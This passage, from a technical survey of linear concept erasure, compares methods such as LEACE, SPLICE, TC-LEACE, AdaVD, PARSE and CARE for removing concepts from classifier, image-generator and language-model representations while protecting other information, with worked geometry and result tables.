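If M and N share only the origin, some matrix sends every vector in M to zero and leaves every vector in N unchanged. In the earlier example, with M through (1, 0) and N through (1, 1), an orthogonal edit that protected N could only turn (1, 0) into (½, ½). The oblique projector with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. However, it also turns (0, 1) into the longer vector (1, 1).

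This stretching gets worse as the angle shrinks. Let m and n be unit vectors in M and N at angle θ, and write n = cosθ m + sinθ w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to m. Since Em = 0 and En = n,

n = En = sinθ Ew.

So Ew has length 1/sinθ, and the norm of E is at least that large. This lower bound is about 5.8 when θ is 10 degrees and about 57 when θ is 1 degree. An edit that preserves the task's directions exactly can therefore greatly distort other parts of a representation.

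SPLICE uses the matrix with the smallest average squared change among those that meet both requirements. In whitened coordinates, it deletes M and keeps both N and every direction perpendicular to M and N. In the example with variances 9 and 1, suppose the task direction is (1, 0). LEACE changes it to (0.9, −0.1), while SPLICE keeps it unchanged and sends x = (6, 1) to (5, 0). The average squared change is only slightly larger with SPLICE, 2 instead of 1.8, because the concept and task directions are 72 degrees apart after whitening.

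SPLICE and LEACE are identical only if M and N are perpendicular after whitening. Being perpendicular in the original coordinates isn't enough. In the same example, the task direction (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), but LEACE still changes it to (1.8, −0.2).

### When SPLICE helps

A linear classifier retrained on the edited representations without penalising large weights makes exactly the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove this from the fact that both edits delete only M, so an invertible linear map converts one edit's output into the other's.

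For one concept direction and one task direction at whitened angle θ, LEACE shrinks the task's covariance vector to sinθ times its whitened length. SPLICE restores the original length by stretching the surviving component by 1/sinθ, which amplifies the noise by the same factor. A retrained classifier can compensate for LEACE's shrinkage with larger weights, so SPLICE can help only if training penalizes large weights or the classifier is not retrained.

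To test the first case, they fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors' biographies, removed gender from its representations, and refitted the final layer with a penalty. They varied how often professors were men in the training data but kept gender and profession independent in the test data. In a similar experiment, they removed language from a classifier of toxic comments in English, German and French. As the association between concept and task grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL in both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of task and concept labels.

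For the second case, they edited the last layer of three Llama models without retraining. The prompts mentioned professions, and each profession had two scores. One measured how strongly stereotypes link the profession to men, and the other how strongly the word's meaning does, as with "waiter" compared to "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds that the model continues with "he" instead of "she". A value of 1 means no effect.

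| Model | Stereotype: original, LEACE, SPLICE | Factual gender: original, LEACE, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.71, 12.14, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.20, 16.32, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.02, 7.68, 13.43 |

Both edits nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. SPLICE kept a stronger effect of factual gender than LEACE in every model, but it still changed the original effect, increasing it by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and reducing it by about 30% in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance in the representations evidently doesn't keep the model's behaviour the same.

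On WinoBias, the earlier test of pronouns and occupations, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other edits in two of the three models. Holstege and colleagues also applied SPLICE to 10,000 photographs of faces, removing the concept of smiling and protecting the concept of glasses. The two labels agreed in 90% of the images. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without, which exaggerated the protected feature.

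The SPLICE paper acknowledges that the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and it gives no theory of when SPLICE should outperform LEACE. The stretching may contribute to these failures, since later layers have to process the distorted representations.

### Reading a concept within a task class

A concept can be guarded over a whole dataset and still be readable among examples with the same task label. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have a chest tube, and that 40 of these 50 have a collapsed lung. Only 10 of the 50 patients without a tube have one. After erasure, one coordinate of the representations has these averages:

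| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 2 | 5 |
| No collapsed lung | −3 | 0 |

This coordinate averages 1 both for patients with a tube and for those without, so it guards the concept. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the coordinate to predict the tube, because patients with a tube score 3 points lower within each diagnosis. The coordinate is also less useful for the task, since treated patients with a collapsed lung now score close to healthy patients.

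*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. The covariance between a representation and the concept is the sum of a part within the task classes and a part between them. If the concept and the task are associated and the task classes have different means, the part between classes isn't zero. To guard the concept over the whole dataset, the part within classes must then cancel it. For binary labels, an edit can therefore guard the concept both overall and within each class only if the concept and task labels are independent or no linear task signal remains.

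SPLICE can't avoid the conflict, because it keeps the task signal by design. He and colleagues instead propose TC-LEACE, which applies LEACE to the covariances within each task class. It removes at most two directions when both labels are binary. In the example, it would remove the 3-point difference within each diagnosis and leave a difference of 3 between the overall averages for patients with and without a tube. The remaining difference gives no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides.

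They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUC values for representations from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays, where 0.5 is chance:

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, over all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
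| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the tube could still be detected among images with the same diagnosis, but LEACE would have passed an audit over all images. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, and the strongest attack scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. TC-LEACE leaked about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did, but avoided three quarters of LEACE's damage to linear prediction of the diagnosis.

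LEACE harmed the diagnosis of collapsed lungs more when there was a tube, as expected from the example. A linear classifier's AUC at separating collapsed lungs with a tube from images with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

Most of the leakage within each diagnosis was nonlinear, so the proof explains only a small part of it. He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same images they then attacked, which removed most of the estimation error. A linear classifier then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses, and TC-LEACE lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. A neural network still reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. When He and colleagues retrained linear classifiers, the results for SPLICE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009, as the theory predicts.

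Another method did worse than no edit. It estimates the tube's average effect on the representations and subtracts that effect from the images with a tube. Because tubes and collapsed lungs usually occur together, this also subtracts part of the signal for a collapsed lung, which creates a new difference between images with and without a tube. Within each diagnosis, a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

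The main result is based on few examples, since each test set had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. After LEACE, the average AUC within task classes was still between 0.860 and 0.900. TC-LEACE reduced the damage to the task mainly for strongly associated pairs, and its average advantage across all pairs wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

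### Disentangling before erasure

LEACE and SPLICE both take the angle between concept and task as given. An invertible linear map leaves the best linear predictions of both labels unchanged, so it cannot change the whitened angle, but a nonlinear map can.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, train a small neural network to transform the representations so that erasing either the concept or the task interferes less with the other, while both stay readable. An ordinary eraser then removes the concept. To measure interference with the task, they calculate how much better a linear probe predicts the task than a constant guess does, and how much of that advantage disappears when LEACE removes the concept. They measure interference with the concept the same way, with the roles reversed.

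They tested seven erasers on four datasets, using representations from frozen models reduced to 128 dimensions. They compared results only where a linear probe's balanced accuracy on the concept was below 55% (chance is 50%). Disentangling before erasing raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 percentage points. The gain was 53.91 points on Waterbirds, where the task is to identify the type of bird and the concept is the background, and 21.31 points on biographies of nurses and surgeons. It was about 6 points on each of the other two datasets, which contain tweets and online comments.

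| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Nurses and surgeons | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| SPLICE | 13.7% | 59.0% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 74.5% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| Disentangling, then SPLICE | 74.2% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 60.6% |

The association in the training data was strongest in Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds of each type appeared on their usual background. Removing the background in that dataset also removed much of what a linear classifier could use to identify the bird. SPLICE did no better than LEACE on any dataset, even though the classifiers were retrained with a penalty on large weights. This may be because Pont and Garth tuned the penalty for each edit.

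Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from disentangling. The network learns a nonlinear transformation using both sets of labels, whereas LEACE alone makes one linear edit. The extra training could also explain why accuracy on Waterbirds was well above that of the unedited representations. With the transformation, the change to the representations is also no longer minimal, as it is with LEACE alone.

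Disentangling before applying LEACE also didn't make the concept harder for a nonlinear probe to recover. On an adjusted scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a neural network scored 74.6 on the background in Waterbirds after LEACE alone and 78.6 with disentangling first. Linear probes trained separately within each task class scored 72.4 after LEACE alone and 60.8 with disentangling first. For the gender of nurses and surgeons, these linear probes scored above 95 with or without disentangling.

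## Protecting other concepts when erasing one from an image generator

Companies that release image generators may need to remove an artist's style, a copyrighted character or a real person's likeness without making the model worse at drawing similar things. The information to protect is a set of neighbouring concepts rather than a task label. Several methods from 2026 protect these concepts by projecting the erase subspace M away from a protected subspace N, which differs from removing the intersection M ∩ N⊥.

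### Where the prompt enters

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps until an image remains. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) into a vector, and in many models these vectors influence the image through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies a token's vector by one matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. At each place in the image, the layer weights each token by how well its key matches the current image and adds the weighted sum of the values, so keys mostly control where things appear and values control what appears.

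Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, erased concepts from the text vectors. They used prompts that combined a concept, such as Van Gogh's style, with many different objects, took the first principal component of the prompts' vectors and projected it out. Because keys and values come from matrix multiplication, they could build the projector into the layers' weights.

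They also found that a model edited by earlier methods to erase "Van Gogh" could still produce his style when the prompt was "Starry Night". So they learned a vector for the style from a reference image and gradually added directions to the erase subspace. A larger subspace blocks more ways of producing the concept but is also more likely to overlap with other concepts.

### Removing everything along the target

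*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaVD, which projects the values instead. AdaVD records the target's value vector t at each layer and token position. During image generation, it projects t out of each value v in the prompt. To erase several targets, it projects out the span of their value vectors.

Wang and colleagues noticed that this sometimes removed too much, so they multiply the subtracted part by a factor. The factor is small when v and t are nearly perpendicular and rises steeply once their cosine passes a threshold. It changes how much AdaVD removes from each token, but not the direction.

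The AdaVD experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator, and two scores. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, so it should fall for the erased concept. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares images from before and after the edit, so it should stay close to zero for other concepts. Erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.5 to 20.3. The FID for five other concepts was between 2.3 and 8.6, compared with 18 to 35 for SPM, a method that trains small add-on modules.

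The remaining damage may come from features that Snoopy shares with other concepts. If t contains a direction common to cartoon characters, removing t also removes part of the representation of Mickey Mouse. The FIDs fit this explanation only partly. Pictures of Mickey (5.7) and SpongeBob (8.6) changed more than those of ordinary dogs (2.3), but so did those of legislators (6.1).

### Projecting away is not intersecting

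The solution in Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, is to subtract from each target direction its component in the protected subspace, and then remove only what remains. With P and Q as the orthogonal projectors onto M and N, the removed subspace is

M′ = all vectors (I − Q)m with m in M.

Every vector in M′ is perpendicular to N, so removing M′ leaves N unchanged. The edit deletes (I − Q)m from a target vector m and leaves Qm, as in the earlier example of two lines at 45 degrees.

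M′ always contains the true intersection M ∩ N⊥, because subtracting the component in N doesn't change a vector of M that is already perpendicular to N. But M′ is usually much larger. It equals (M + N) ∩ N⊥, and its dimension is that of M minus that of M ∩ N. In the earlier case of two 20-dimensional subspaces in general position, M ∩ N⊥ contained only zero, while M′ has 20 dimensions.

The subspaces M′ and M ∩ N⊥ are equal exactly when P and Q commute. If PQ = QP, then (I − Q)P is the projector onto M ∩ N⊥, so its range, M′, is that intersection. Conversely, suppose M′ = M ∩ N⊥. Then for every m in M, (I − Q)m lies in M, and so does Qm. So QP = PQP, and since PQP is symmetric, QP = PQ.

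### One target and one protected direction

Let the protected direction be n = (1, 0) and the target be m = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the angle between them has cosine 0.6, so it is about 53 degrees. M and N are the lines through m and n.

| Edit | Target m becomes | Protected n becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove M ∩ N⊥ | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Remove M | (0, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Remove M′ | (0.6, 0) | (1, 0) |

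No nonzero multiple of m is perpendicular to n, so the true intersection contains only zero and the first edit erases nothing. The second edit erases m completely but shortens n to 0.8 and turns it by 37 degrees. The third edit removes the second coordinate, which keeps n exactly and leaves 0.6 of m's length, along n.

No orthogonal projection can both erase m and keep n. If E is symmetric, Em = 0 and En = n, then

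m·n = m·En = Em·n = 0,

but here m·n is 0.6. We therefore have to choose between complete erasure and exact protection, unless we use an oblique projector, as SPLICE does, which here would stretch some other vectors by 25%.

Whether the leftover 0.6 matters depends on what n represents. After the third edit, the target is a weaker version of the protected concept. If m is Van Gogh's style and n is a direction common to many painters, the model may produce a generic painting, which could be what the developer wants. If the protected list includes "Starry Night", the leftover could still carry Van Gogh's style.

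Removing M′ works badly when the target lies very close to N. If the angle between m and N is 10 degrees, the edit leaves 98% of m's length. Yet any unprotected concept with a component along (I − Q)m loses all of that component, even though (I − Q)m is only 17% as long as m and could be mostly estimation error.

### Searching for what to erase and what to protect

Saha and colleagues' method, PARSE, builds M and N from the text encoder's vocabulary. It measures how each token changes the model's noise predictions and finds the tokens whose effects are most like the target's. It marks one of these tokens for erasure if images generated from it show the target. All other tokens go on the protected list, which has about 40,000 entries on average.

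The method can't use the full protected list. Stable Diffusion 1.4 computes values from 768-dimensional text vectors, so the list's 40,000 vectors would almost certainly span the whole space and leave no direction to erase. The exact guarantee therefore covers only the smaller subspace that the method protects.

PARSE then attacks its own edit by optimising a new text vector until the edited model draws the target again. It computes the part of the resulting value vector that is perpendicular to everything already erased or protected. If this part is more than 0.6 times as long as the whole vector, PARSE adds its direction to the erase subspace. It repeats this up to five times. Because of the threshold, PARSE adds nothing for a vector within about 37 degrees of the span of the erased and protected directions, even if that vector brings the target back.

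The table compares PARSE with AdaVD on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The percentages are the share of attempts that produced the erased concept. In the attack, an adversary optimises a text vector to recover the concept. FID measures the quality of images generated from everyday captions, and the unedited model scores 14.23.

| Measure | Unedited | AdaVD | PARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ordinary prompts | 76.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
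| Van Gogh, attack | 65.5% | 74.8% | 6.0% |
| Garbage truck, ordinary prompts | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Garbage truck, attack | 97.1% | 95.5% | 8.6% |
| FID after erasing Van Gogh | 14.23 | 14.40 | 14.30 |
| FID after erasing garbage truck | 14.23 | 14.93 | 14.42 |

AdaVD stopped garbage trucks from appearing under ordinary prompts but gave almost no protection against the attack. Most of PARSE's advantage comes from its vocabulary search and repeated attacks rather than its protective projection. With the search and repeated attacks but without the projection, the Van Gogh rate was 1.0% and the garbage truck rate was 1.2%. The projection alone lowered these rates only from 76% to 72% and from 96% to 92%, respectively.

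Adding protection to those two steps lowered the FID by 0.10 when erasing Van Gogh and by 0.13 when erasing garbage trucks. The improvement was larger for nudity, where the FID fell from 15.20 to 14.24. Protection also slightly improved erasure in these tests, which the geometry doesn't predict, since protection leaves part of the target's vector in place.

### CARE: a softer form of protection

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, avoid a sharp boundary around the protected subspace. Their method, CARE, records the value vectors of about six concepts to keep, called anchors. If R is the second-moment matrix of these vectors, CARE replaces AdaVD's direction t with

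d = (R + γI)⁻¹t,

and removes the component along d instead. This shrinks the parts of t that lie in directions where the anchors are strong. In the language of the earlier section on conceptors, d is a multiple of (NOT C)t, where C is the conceptor fitted to the anchors with regularisation constant γ.

As γ approaches zero, the direction of d approaches that of (I − Q)t, and CARE protects the anchors' span exactly. As γ grows, d turns towards t and CARE becomes AdaVD. In the example with cosine 0.6, if n is the only anchor and the edit has full strength, the results are:

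| γ | Length left of target m | Length subtracted from n |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.60 |

Upman and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for cartoon characters and 0.2 for styles. At these settings the protection is approximate, and only experiments can show whether it is good enough. They used the same generator and scores as Wang and colleagues and copied AdaVD's results from that paper:

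| Erased concept | CLIP score: unedited, AdaVD, CARE | Similar concept | FID: AdaVD, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.5, 20.3, 19.4 | Mickey Mouse | 5.7, 4.4 |
| Van Gogh | 29.2, 24.9, 23.6 | Picasso | 6.8, 5.9 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.8, 20.7, 18.4 | Tom Cruise | 13.1, 5.9 |
| Melania Trump | 29.8, 23.3, 21.9 | Anne Hathaway | 6.5, 6.9 |

CARE erased all four targets more strongly and usually changed similar concepts less. It did worse at erasing Snoopy and Mickey together, since Mickey's CLIP score fell only to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

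In the full results of the Snoopy test, erasing Snoopy with CARE lowered SpongeBob's CLIP score from 27.3 to 22.7 and Mickey's from 26.5 to 23.9, whereas AdaVD left both almost unchanged. These drops are hard to reconcile with CARE's lower FIDs, because images that hardly changed should match their prompts about as well as before. By CLIP score, CARE did more damage to the protected concepts than AdaVD, though Upman and colleagues treat that measure as secondary.

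Too much protection prevents erasure. In a smaller test, Bruce Lee's CLIP score stayed near the unedited model's, at about 30, with γ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, but fell to 17.2 with γ = 0.2. Erasure was also weaker when the anchors were closely related to Bruce Lee. The score then fell only to 22.9, presumably because the protected directions included much of what identifies him.

### Double projections: replacing the target

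Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, edit the matrix W that turns text vectors into keys or values. They choose a replacement m* for the target m, such as "bus" for "garbage truck", and require the new matrix to give the same output for m as the old matrix gave for m*. The new matrix must also give the same output as the old one for every protected text vector.

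Let w = (I − Q)m be the part of the target perpendicular to the protected text vectors. For one target, the solution multiplies each text vector by

E = I + (m* − m)wᵀ/|w|²

before applying the old W. Since w·m = |w|², E sends m to m*. Since w is perpendicular to N, E leaves every protected vector unchanged. Both properties are exact as long as m doesn't lie in N.

The earlier edits are special cases of this formula. If m* is zero, E is the oblique projector that sends m to zero and keeps N. If m* is Qm, E is the orthogonal projection that removes M′. For any other replacement, E turns m into something else rather than erasing it. The edit again distorts other vectors, because an unprotected vector along w moves by |m* − m|/|w| times its length. For a fixed replacement, this factor grows without limit as the target approaches N.

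Zhang and colleagues compared this with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), an earlier method that fits a new matrix to the same two requirements by least squares. They erased ten objects and five painters' styles, one at a time, and used automatic classifiers to check which concept each image showed. They also tested the objects on FLUX, a more recent generator. The table gives averages:

| Measure | Stable Diffusion, objects | Stable Diffusion, styles | FLUX, objects |
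|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognised before | 85.9% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| After UCE | 7.8% | 14.5% | 23.9% |
| After double projections | 0.8% | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| Drop for other concepts, UCE | 6.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Drop for other concepts, double projections | 2.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |

Double projections did better on every average. Zhang and colleagues attribute UCE's damage to its least-squares compromise, but this can't be the whole explanation, because when the target and protected vectors are linearly independent, one matrix can satisfy every requirement, and a pure least-squares fit would too. The difference may come from extra terms that stabilise UCE's calculation, or from protected lists so long that the requirements conflict.

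The remaining 2.4-point drop also shows the limits of an exact guarantee. The theorem covers the text vectors on the protected list, but the vectors that reach cross-attention depend on a token's position and the other words in the prompt as well. A protected word's vector in a real prompt can therefore have a component outside N. In FLUX, Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layer, before position and context have any effect, which may help explain the smaller drop.

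*HOSE* (2026) similarly allows changes to a layer's parameters only in directions orthogonal to the preserved concepts. It also adjusts the permitted directions from layer to layer.

### Rotation as an alternative

In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) rotate the outputs of the key and value matrices instead of deleting part of them. A rotation preserves every length and angle, which they argue is important for image quality, but this also means it can't send a nonzero vector to zero. If a rotation keeps a protected vector n fixed and n has a cosine of 0.6 with the target, the rotated target must also have a cosine of 0.6 with n. The target can therefore be rotated exactly onto a replacement only if the replacement makes the same angles with the protected vectors as the target did.

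Sun and colleagues accept an approximate solution, so they can measure how well other concepts are protected but can't guarantee it. When they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once, a face recogniser's accuracy on those celebrities fell from 99.2% to 3.4%. Its accuracy on 100 other celebrities fell from 97.5% to 94.4%. UCE left 58.7% of the erased celebrities recognisable and reduced accuracy on the others to 76.8%.

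## Removing subspaces shared across tasks or languages in language models

The edits described so far remove a concept chosen in advance. Researchers also use projection to explore a model. They look for directions that several sets of representations share, or that separate the sets, and remove those directions to see what changes. The methods in this section all use principal components and thresholds rather than computing the intersection projector, though it seems naturally suited to this use.

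### Finding directions that many tasks use

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, look for a subspace that a model uses during decoding whatever the task. They gave several models 128 prompts from each of eight sets of questions and recorded the representation at one layer for each decoding step. They then found the subspace in four steps:

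1. Subtract each task's mean from its representations and pool equal numbers from every task.
2. Compute the principal components of the pool and keep enough of them to account for 95% of the variance.
3. For each task, calculate what share of its variance lies along each component.
4. Call a component shared if this share is at least 0.001 in every task.

At layer 10 of Llama 2 7B, the second step kept 2,989 of 4,096 dimensions and the fourth kept 109 of those. In randomised versions of the data, almost no components passed.

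The method keeps the pooled principal components that pass a threshold, and these need not span the exact intersection. Suppose that one task's representations vary only along (1, 0) and another's only along (1, 1), with equal variance. These two lines intersect only at the origin. The pooled components are the lines' bisector and the direction perpendicular to it, and each task has 85% of its variance along the first and 15% along the second. With a threshold of 10%, the method would keep both components and so treat the whole plane as shared.

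An exact intersection would have been useless, though. Each task contributed 2,320 representations, which span at most 2,319 dimensions after centring, and eight subspaces of that size in a 4,096-dimensional space generally share only the origin.

The size of the shared subspace depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 0.01 leaves one component, and lowering it to 0.0001 leaves 2,353. With 13 tasks instead of eight, no component passed for every task in Llama 2 7B, so Shao and colleagues also accept components that pass for at least eight of the 13, which gives 35. The subspace also changed when the model sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. The new subspace was on average 57 to 71 degrees from the old one.

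### Why high variance proves little

The selection rule guarantees that the shared subspace contains an unusually large part of each representation. A random 109-dimensional subspace contains 109/4,096, or 2.7%, of a representation's squared length on average. Each of the 109 shared components accounts for at least 0.1% of every task's variance, so together they account for at least 10.9% of the variance that the second step kept. Choosing 109 of the 2,989 components at random would give 3.6% on average.

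High variance therefore doesn't show that the model uses these directions to choose its next token. It also makes a random subspace a weak control, because removing the shared subspace takes away much more of the representation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which projects a subspace out of a model during fine-tuning, acknowledges this problem with its control. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions, at the same layers, but contained a much smaller share of the representation. The experiment also used only one random subspace, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies between random subspaces. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also matches its random subspaces by number of dimensions.

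Shao and colleagues add two controls that match the energy removed, which is the average squared length of what the edit subtracts. Both use pooled components that failed the sharing test. One control keeps the number of directions the same and scales the subtracted part until the energy matches. The other subtracts each component once but uses more directions, and it needed 1,843 to match full removal of the shared subspace.

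The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

| Questions | Unedited | Shared subspace removed | Same number of other directions, scaled up | 1,843 other directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7% | 21.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.4% | 27.0% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
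| OpenBookQA | 51.2% | 27.2% | 45.4% | 48.0% |
| StrategyQA | 55.5% | 54.9% | 49.2% | 51.5% |
| AQuA | 17.7% | 16.1% | 18.5% | 16.5% |

On the first three tests, removing the shared subspace lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing, while both controls lowered it far less. The last two tests are not very informative, because the unedited model was already close to guessing. Attenuating the shared component had a much milder effect than erasing it. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 50.2% after subtracting half of the component and 38.6% after subtracting three quarters.

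The amount of energy removed can't explain the damage, but the concentration of variance might, because the controls spread the same energy over many weaker directions. *H-Probes* (2026), which tests whether models use a subspace that represents tree structures, compares its edit with edits to a random subspace and to the same number of leading principal components. The principal-component control would be a harder test for the shared subspace too, but it might not settle the question, because the leading components of the pool are probably also the ones that pass the sharing threshold.

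A selective effect would be more convincing. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) removes a subspace that tracks how many characters a model has written on the current line. The model's predictions get much worse only when the next token is a line break, a pattern that general damage would be unlikely to produce. Removing a subspace that supposedly serves every task can't show this kind of selectivity, because it should harm performance on all of them.

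### Putting the removed component back

Shao and colleagues also took questions that a model got wrong only after the edit and restored the shared component from the unedited run. When they restored it at every decoding step, the model got all of these multiple-choice questions right again, in three models and at three layers. Restoring the other components instead never helped. Both results follow from the design, because restoring everything the edit removed recreates the original representation, and the edit never changed the other components.

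A more informative test restored the component from a different question. For seven of nine combinations of model and layer, this worked nearly as well as using the component from the same question. At layer 10 of Llama 2 7B, for instance, it rescued 78.7% of the answers, compared with 75.1%. Both exceptions were at layer 24, where the rate for Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 100% to 24.6%.

If a component from another question works just as well, the component probably doesn't carry the answer and may mostly carry something that is the same for every question. The method subtracts each task's mean when it looks for the subspace, but the edit removes the whole component, including its average value. The later layers may then fail because they receive input unlike what they normally receive. Replacing the component with its average, as LEACE does, instead of with zero would test this.

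Other results also make it harder to interpret the subspace as a general channel for decisions. When Shao and colleagues estimated the subspace without data from the task being tested, removing it lowered average accuracy across eight tasks from 40.1% to 33.9%, while a random control left it at 40.3%. This is good evidence that some of the effect carries over to new tasks. But accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell only from 54.1% to 50.0%, a much smaller drop than in the table, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

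They also argue that the subspace has to be estimated from decoding, because removing one estimated from the prompt has little effect. With 48 directions, removing the decoding subspace lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points across seven tests, while removing the prompt subspace raised it by 0.2. The two subspaces were on average 80 degrees apart, compared with about 85 degrees for random subspaces.

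Another of their experiments, with 126 directions, partly contradicts this:

| Questions | Unedited | Decoding subspace removed | Prompt subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 55.6% | 23.8% | 20.4% | 54.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1% | 27.9% | 23.0% | 52.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 57.8% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 58.8% |
| BoolQ | 68.0% | 50.8% | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 0.3% | 19.1% | 19.4% |

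Removing the prompt subspace hurt performance as much as removing the decoding subspace on the first three tests. Only removing the decoding subspace ruined performance on GSM8K, a set of math problems for which the model writes out a solution. So the decoding subspace seems to matter specifically for writing, but removing either subspace can disrupt multiple-choice answers.

Loss of fluency is hard to separate from loss of ability when the model writes its answers. Removing the shared subspace lowered average accuracy on written answers from 27.4% to 15.1%. It also lowered the share of answers that the model ended on its own from 91% to 45%, and made the average answer more than 50% longer.

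The effect also appears in a large model, Llama 2 70B. At one layer, only two components passed the threshold, and removing them lowered accuracy on four tests by an average of 20.3 points. The experiments show that accuracy depends on these components having roughly their usual values. They don't show that the components matter because many tasks share them, or that the model uses them to compare possible answers.

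Shao and colleagues also protect the shared subspace by projecting it out of steering vectors, so that steering does not change the shared component. For three tasks, between 39 and 41% of the steering vector's length was in the shared subspace. Projecting this part out improved the result for the worst prompt wording in one task and made it slightly worse in the other two.

### Finding directions that separate languages

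In the language experiments, researchers look for how sets of representations differ instead of what they share. Earlier work by Zhao and colleagues suggested that weakening the language component in a model's middle layers improves its reasoning in many languages. Punglia and colleagues test this on 7,500 mathematics problems, each in eleven languages, using two ways of estimating a language subspace.

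The first method averages the representations of each language and takes the main directions in which the eleven averages differ. These directions span at most ten dimensions. The second method subtracts from each representation the average over all translations of the same problem, rescales the remainder to length one, and computes the principal components of the rescaled vectors. These components can span more than ten dimensions.

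Neither method captures everything that changes in translation. Punglia and colleagues measured the share of the squared difference between two translations that lies in each method's ten-dimensional subspace, at the layers where the first method captured least. On a second set of 250 problems, the first method captured 24 to 45% and the second 30 to 46%, depending on the model. At layer 18 of Qwen 2.5 7B, on held-out problems from the original set, increasing the second subspace from 10 to 100 dimensions raised its share from 48% to 74%. A random 100-dimensional subspace captured 2.8%, which matches the expected share of 100/3,584.

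As an earlier section explained, new probes still identified the language almost perfectly after erasure, while existing probes often failed. The controls show how little even that failure means. The table gives the accuracy of existing probes after the removal of ten dimensions:

| Subspace removed | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 | R1-Distill | GLM-Z1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between language means | 35.7% | 24.3% | 94.6% | 33.7% |
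| Differences between translations | 44.1% | 29.6% | 92.5% | 49.4% |
| Leading principal components | 36.4% | 18.6% | 99.2% | 29.1% |
| Random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the leading principal components, which Punglia and colleagues computed without language labels, did about as much damage as the first two methods. The comparison with the random control is therefore not enough to show that those methods found something specific to language. The language subspaces may still be specific, though. The data contain every problem in eleven languages, so language is probably one of the main sources of variance, and the leading components may themselves be largely about language.

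### Three edits at different strengths

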